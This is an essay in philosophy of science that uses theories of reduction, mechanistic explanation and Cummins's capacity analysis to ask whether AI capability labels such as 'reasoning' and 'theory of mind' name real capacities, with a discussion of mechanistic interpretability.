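In 1956 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a definition of reduction that does not use bridge laws. As Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, summarize it, a theory T₂ reduces to a theory T₁ if and only if:

1. T₂ has some terms that T₁ lacks.
2. T₁ can explain all the observations that T₂ can explain.
3. T₁ is at least as well systematized as T₂, which means roughly that it explains at least as much for its complexity.

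The definition assumes that both theories describe observations in the same words. Scientists don't have to translate T₂'s theoretical terms, because they can drop them and use T₁ instead.

For capability talk, the observations would be the answers that models give. Anyone with a model's parameters can calculate the probability of each answer without mentioning reasoning. If explaining an answer only means deriving it, the second condition seems easy to meet. The third is harder, because the calculation involves billions of numbers and covers one model, while the short sentence about coding and mathematics covers hundreds. *On the concept of systematization in the Kemeny-Oppenheim approach to intertheoretical reduction* (2024) points out that Kemeny and Oppenheim never clearly defined systematization, so it is unclear how to compare the two.

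If capability talk explains no observations, the second condition is trivially met, because any theory, even one about the weather, can then explain everything that capability talk explains.

Oppenheim and Putnam noticed another way to get a reduction too easily. Suppose "Tran" means the property of being an atom of a transparent substance. One could then "explain" why water is transparent by saying that all its atoms are Tran. To prevent this, they require a theory about atoms to use the terms that scientists normally use for atoms. A similar rule is necessary for AI. Otherwise, someone could define an "R-parameter" as a parameter of a model that reasons well and then attribute the model's reasoning to its R-parameters without explaining it.

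### A corrected image of the old theory

Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle developed the New Wave model of reduction, which starts from the fact that most reduced theories are partly false. Real gases do not obey the ideal gas law exactly, for example, and nobody can validly derive a falsehood from true premises. In this model, scientists instead derive an *image* of the old theory, a set of statements in the new theory's vocabulary that can serve the old theory's purposes. They do this without bridge laws, and a list of paired terms then shows how to turn the image into the old principles. The things the old theory described survive under new names if the match is close, but scientists conclude that they never existed if it is poor.

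*Mind-brain reduction* (Patricia Churchland, 1982) arranges historical cases on a range from retention to replacement. The gas law is near the retention end because temperature survives as the average energy of molecules. Phlogiston, which burning things supposedly released, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat, are at the replacement end because scientists now deny that either exists.

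She also puts Newtonian mass towards the replacement end, although physicists still use the word "mass". Mass is an intrinsic property of a body in Newton's mechanics, but in special relativity, as she describes it, mass is a relation between a body and a frame of reference. Relativity contains an image of Newton's laws that explains why they worked as well as they did, but in her view it contains nothing identical to Newton's mass.

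Capability labels could be corrected in a similar way. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a puzzle game depended on two settings, though people usually speak as if reasoning belonged to the model alone. A better theory might describe a relation between a model and a way of running it. "This model's reasoning" would then be incomplete without saying how the model is run, just as "this body's speed" is incomplete without saying relative to what.

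Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, objects that only one part of the New Wave model is new. Schaffner had already proposed deriving a corrected theory that resembles the original, and relaxing the required resemblance produces the range from retention to replacement. The new part is a rule that the image may use only the reducing theory's vocabulary. Endicott thinks the history of science counts against this rule, because theories at neighbouring levels influence each other. For example, "cistron" supposedly belongs to molecular genetics, but the concept arose from the search for something that did the job of Mendel's gene. Without the rule, he argues, the New Wave model is just Schaffner's and needs bridge laws again.

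Endicott also denies that false theories are a special problem for Nagel. A derivation uses bridge laws and simplifying assumptions as well as the reducing theory, so a false conclusion may come from a false bridge law or simplifying assumption.

His point about vocabulary applies to AI research. People who study a model's internals often name its parts after what those parts do, as in "addition circuit". A theory of models' internals will therefore probably borrow some terms from descriptions of capabilities, but it could still explain things that those descriptions cannot.

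The New Wave model of reduction requires less of capability talk than Nagel's original model does, because it allows the old principles to be false. For example, "Training on mathematics improves reasoning" is too simple to be true, but a theory of training might still yield a similar statement that holds where the old one holds and accounts for the cases where it fails. The model still needs an old principle for the new statement to resemble, so it doesn't apply to a label that appears in no principle.

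### Explaining by mechanisms

A mechanistic explanation does not have to start from a theory. According to Carl Craver, one of the approach's main defenders, it explains what a whole system does by the organized activities of its parts. For example, a biologist can explain how a kidney regulates the blood by describing what its filters and tubules do.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a kind of reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Craver denies that it is, while William Bechtel seems to think it is compatible with a modest form of reductionism. Nagel himself wrote that finding the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions for headaches would explain headaches. This looks more like searching for a mechanism than deriving a theory.

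Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish explaining an event by its causes from explaining why a regularity holds. Suppose a balloon pops while being heated with a hair dryer. The gas law helps explain the pop because it describes how heating affects a gas. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only describes the expansion more precisely. That explanation has to include something about the mechanism, here the molecules, though it doesn't need every detail.

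Capability talk can help explain events in the same way. If training on code reliably improves coding, that may explain why a model's new version fixes a bug that the old one missed. But to explain why such training improves coding, we need to know what it changes inside the model.

### Effects and capacities

Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, goes further and argues that laws never explain the things that fall under them. They describe what happens, but not how or why. One of his examples is the McGurk effect, in which people hear a consonant like the one the speaker's mouth appears to make. A psychologist cannot explain why someone misheard a consonant by citing the McGurk effect, because the mishearing is an instance of it. Cummins uses the word "effect" for a regularity like this, which is characteristic of one kind of system and itself needs an explanation.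 He thinks psychologists have many effects and few explanations for them.

If Siegel and Craver are right about the balloon, Cummins's claim is too strong, because a law can help to explain a particular event. But Cummins is right that a law cannot explain why it holds. Nagel would agree, since the purpose of deriving a law is to explain it. Cummins and Nagel differ more about what else there is to explain. Cummins says that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as the capacity to see depth or learn a language, and that many effects are by-products of how a system exercises a capacity.

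He illustrates this with two multiplying machines. M1 uses the method that children learn at school, calculating a row for each digit of the multiplier and then adding the rows. M2 uses repeated addition, so it calculates 24 × N by adding N 24 times. The amount of work grows differently in the two machines:

| Multiplier | Rows that M1 calculates | Additions that M2 performs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 12 |
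| 24 | 2 | 24 |
| 99 | 2 | 99 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 |

Both machines can multiply, but M2 takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while M1 takes about the same time for both. Cummins calls the pattern in M2 the linearity effect. Nobody would develop a theory just to explain it, but it shows which method a machine uses even when both machines always give the same answers.

Such evidence can mislead, because a third machine, M3, could calculate products in some other way and time its answers to imitate M2. A researcher might detect the imitation by disabling the timer or trying very large numbers. Language models learn from what people write, so they too might reproduce the typical mistakes of a method they do not use.

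Cummins explains a capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities and a program that organizes them. A person's capacity to multiply 27 by 32 includes the capacities to multiply 2 by 7 and to add 5 and 1. These are still capacities of the whole person, so a complete explanation also has to show how the brain carries them out. The analysis does not need a law about everything that multiplies. A law about how long multipliers take would be false, because M1 and M2 differ, but we can still explain how each of them works.

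The analysis does need a narrow regularity. Cummins treats a capacity as a complex disposition, which a system has if it satisfies a law about its particular kind of system. An example is "Given two numerals, M1 returns the numeral for their product." This law is as narrow as the claims Harding and Sharadin's analysis produces, which cover one model and one task.

According to Cummins, analyzing a capacity into simpler ones explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind, and when the program that joins them is complex. By this standard, dividing reasoning into logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and planning explains almost nothing, because the parts are about as sophisticated as the whole and no program joins them. A longer list of subskills may be a useful catalogue, but it is still not an analysis in Cummins's sense.

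### From Sally's marble to "theory of mind"

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The question is where Sally will look first, and the right answer is the basket.

One can analyse the capacity to answer such questions into four simpler ones:

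1. Keep a record of where the marble is.
2. Notice which characters can see each event.
3. Store, for each character, the last place where she knew the marble to be.
4. When someone asks where a character will look, give the place stored for her.

Each of the four steps is much simpler than understanding a mind, and their order matters, so this is the kind of analysis that Cummins wants. It may still be wrong about a particular model, because a system could also answer "the basket" by always naming the first place in the story. A tester doesn't need a law about theory of mind to tell the two kinds of system apart. The tester can change the story so that Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble. A system that works by the four steps will then say that Sally will look in the box, while the other will still say the basket.

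The broad label is much harder to analyse. "Theory of mind" also covers noticing sarcasm, guessing what a customer wants and seeing that a joke has embarrassed someone. Many of these cases allow more than one acceptable response. Cummins describes the same problem for chess. Good players may choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on different days, so no single function from positions to moves amounts to playing intelligent chess. In practice, the only way to specify such a function is to write a program that plays. But then there is no description of the capacity apart from the proposed explanation, and no clear way to compare rival explanations of it. Accurate predictions would not show which explanation is right, because a theory can fit all the data without describing any mechanism.

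Suppose that one researcher explains a model's theory of mind by how the model tracks what characters have seen, and another by how it links situations to emotions. They may both be right about different tests. Unless they agree on what a model with theory of mind should be able to do, they are not disagreeing about the same capacity. The vagueness of the label causes this problem, even though neither explanation is required to include a law.

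They could stipulate that "theory of mind" means success on stories like the one about Sally. That would make an analysis possible but leave sarcasm and embarrassment unexplained. A better reply is that scientists often begin with a vague target and sharpen it as they learn more, as geneticists did with the gene. Cummins adds that the life sciences made a lot of progress before anyone knew what physical processes made things alive. A vague label can therefore be a reasonable starting point for research. But the research may end with explanations of several separate capacities and none of "theory of mind" as a whole.

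### What findings about a model's internals explain

Mechanistic interpretability is research into how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that it aims to explain how a network generalizes, meaning how it uses patterns in its training data to handle new data. They point out that researchers know every parameter and can calculate every output, yet do not understand the network. If so, the calculation that seemed to satisfy Kemeny and Oppenheim's second condition does not explain the network in the sense that matters here.

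Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activity, layer by layer. A description of M1's method would be behaviourally faithful to M2, because it gives the same products, but it would get M2's steps wrong.

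They define explanatory faithfulness for one model and one range of inputs, so an explanation of how a model answers questions about Sally might not apply to another model, or to the same model when it detects sarcasm. They say the whole project depends on the unproved conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, emphasize that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a careful description of what needs explaining. They think that researchers should support this description with more than benchmark scores, by also examining unusual cases, how a model's performance breaks down, and other signs that it uses a particular algorithm. The story in which Sally watches through the window is a test of this kind.

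The two papers disagree about whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true division. One popular method yields more or fewer parts depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers have no principled way to decide between the results. Williams and colleagues suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. They also reject the charge that interpretability is reductionist, because looking for mechanisms does not require treating the smallest parts as the most real.

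Researchers could test the analysis of the Sally question on either view. If a model separately stores where Sally thinks the marble is, altering only that stored location should change its answer about where she will look, but not its answer about where the marble is. A successful test would explain part of what people call theory of mind in that model. It would not show that other models work the same way, or that the label refers to one thing.

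### If capability talk is not a theory

Paul Churchland argued that we should abandon talk of beliefs and desires, as scientists abandoned talk of phlogiston. His argument requires such talk to be a theory with laws that can be false. If capability talk has no such laws, nobody can reduce it as a theory, or refute and eliminate it as one. This is hardly a point in its favour, because it avoids refutation only by containing few general claims. Any generalization it does contain can still be false individually. For example, if a new generation of models were excellent at coding and poor at mathematics, this would refute the claim that the two go together, but people could go on using both labels.

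Researchers can still take each label separately, explaining the capacity if the label picks out a definite one, as "multiplication" does, and splitting the label if it covers several. If disabling part of a model ruined its answers about Sally but left its recognition of embarrassment intact, that would be a reason to split "theory of mind". Geneticists kept talking about genes after they distinguished mutons, recons and cistrons, and a split label might survive in the same way.

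Hooker and Bickle would get rid of labels more readily. When a term for what something does applies to things with different mechanisms, Bickle concludes that the term refers to nothing. *Post-structuralist angst*, Endicott's review of Bickle's book, calls this eliminative materialism in disguise and objects that it would also remove such terms from successful sciences. M1 and M2 illustrate the problem. They work differently, but a shopkeeper can rely on either to calculate a bill. A difference in mechanism is a reason to split a label only if someone's explanations or predictions depend on that difference.

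Dropping a label altogether requires stronger evidence. Before Copernicus, people thought they could see a great sphere of stars turning round the Earth. Patricia Churchland points out that Newton's infinite universe had no room for such a sphere. The stars were still there. Likewise, someone who denies that "theory of mind" names anything in language models can accept all their answers to false-belief questions about Sally. The case for dropping the label would be strong if its tests had nothing in common beyond what they share with every other test, and if models passed them by unrelated means.

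People might keep using a label even then. Endicott thinks philosophers have overlooked theories that scientists can neither reduce nor replace. He suggests keeping these theories and identifying the individual things they describe with things that a more basic theory describes. This is unusually easy with an AI model, because each time it answers "the basket", its developer can in principle record the whole calculation that produced the answer and call that calculation an exercise of theory of mind. But these records would not show what the calculations have in common.

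Whether scientists keep an old word also depends partly on convenience. According to Patricia Churchland, it can depend on whether they want to preserve past habits of thought, how much confusion the word would cause, and even what helps them win grants. So if researchers still use "theory of mind" and "reasoning" in twenty years, that will be weak evidence that either term names a single capacity.
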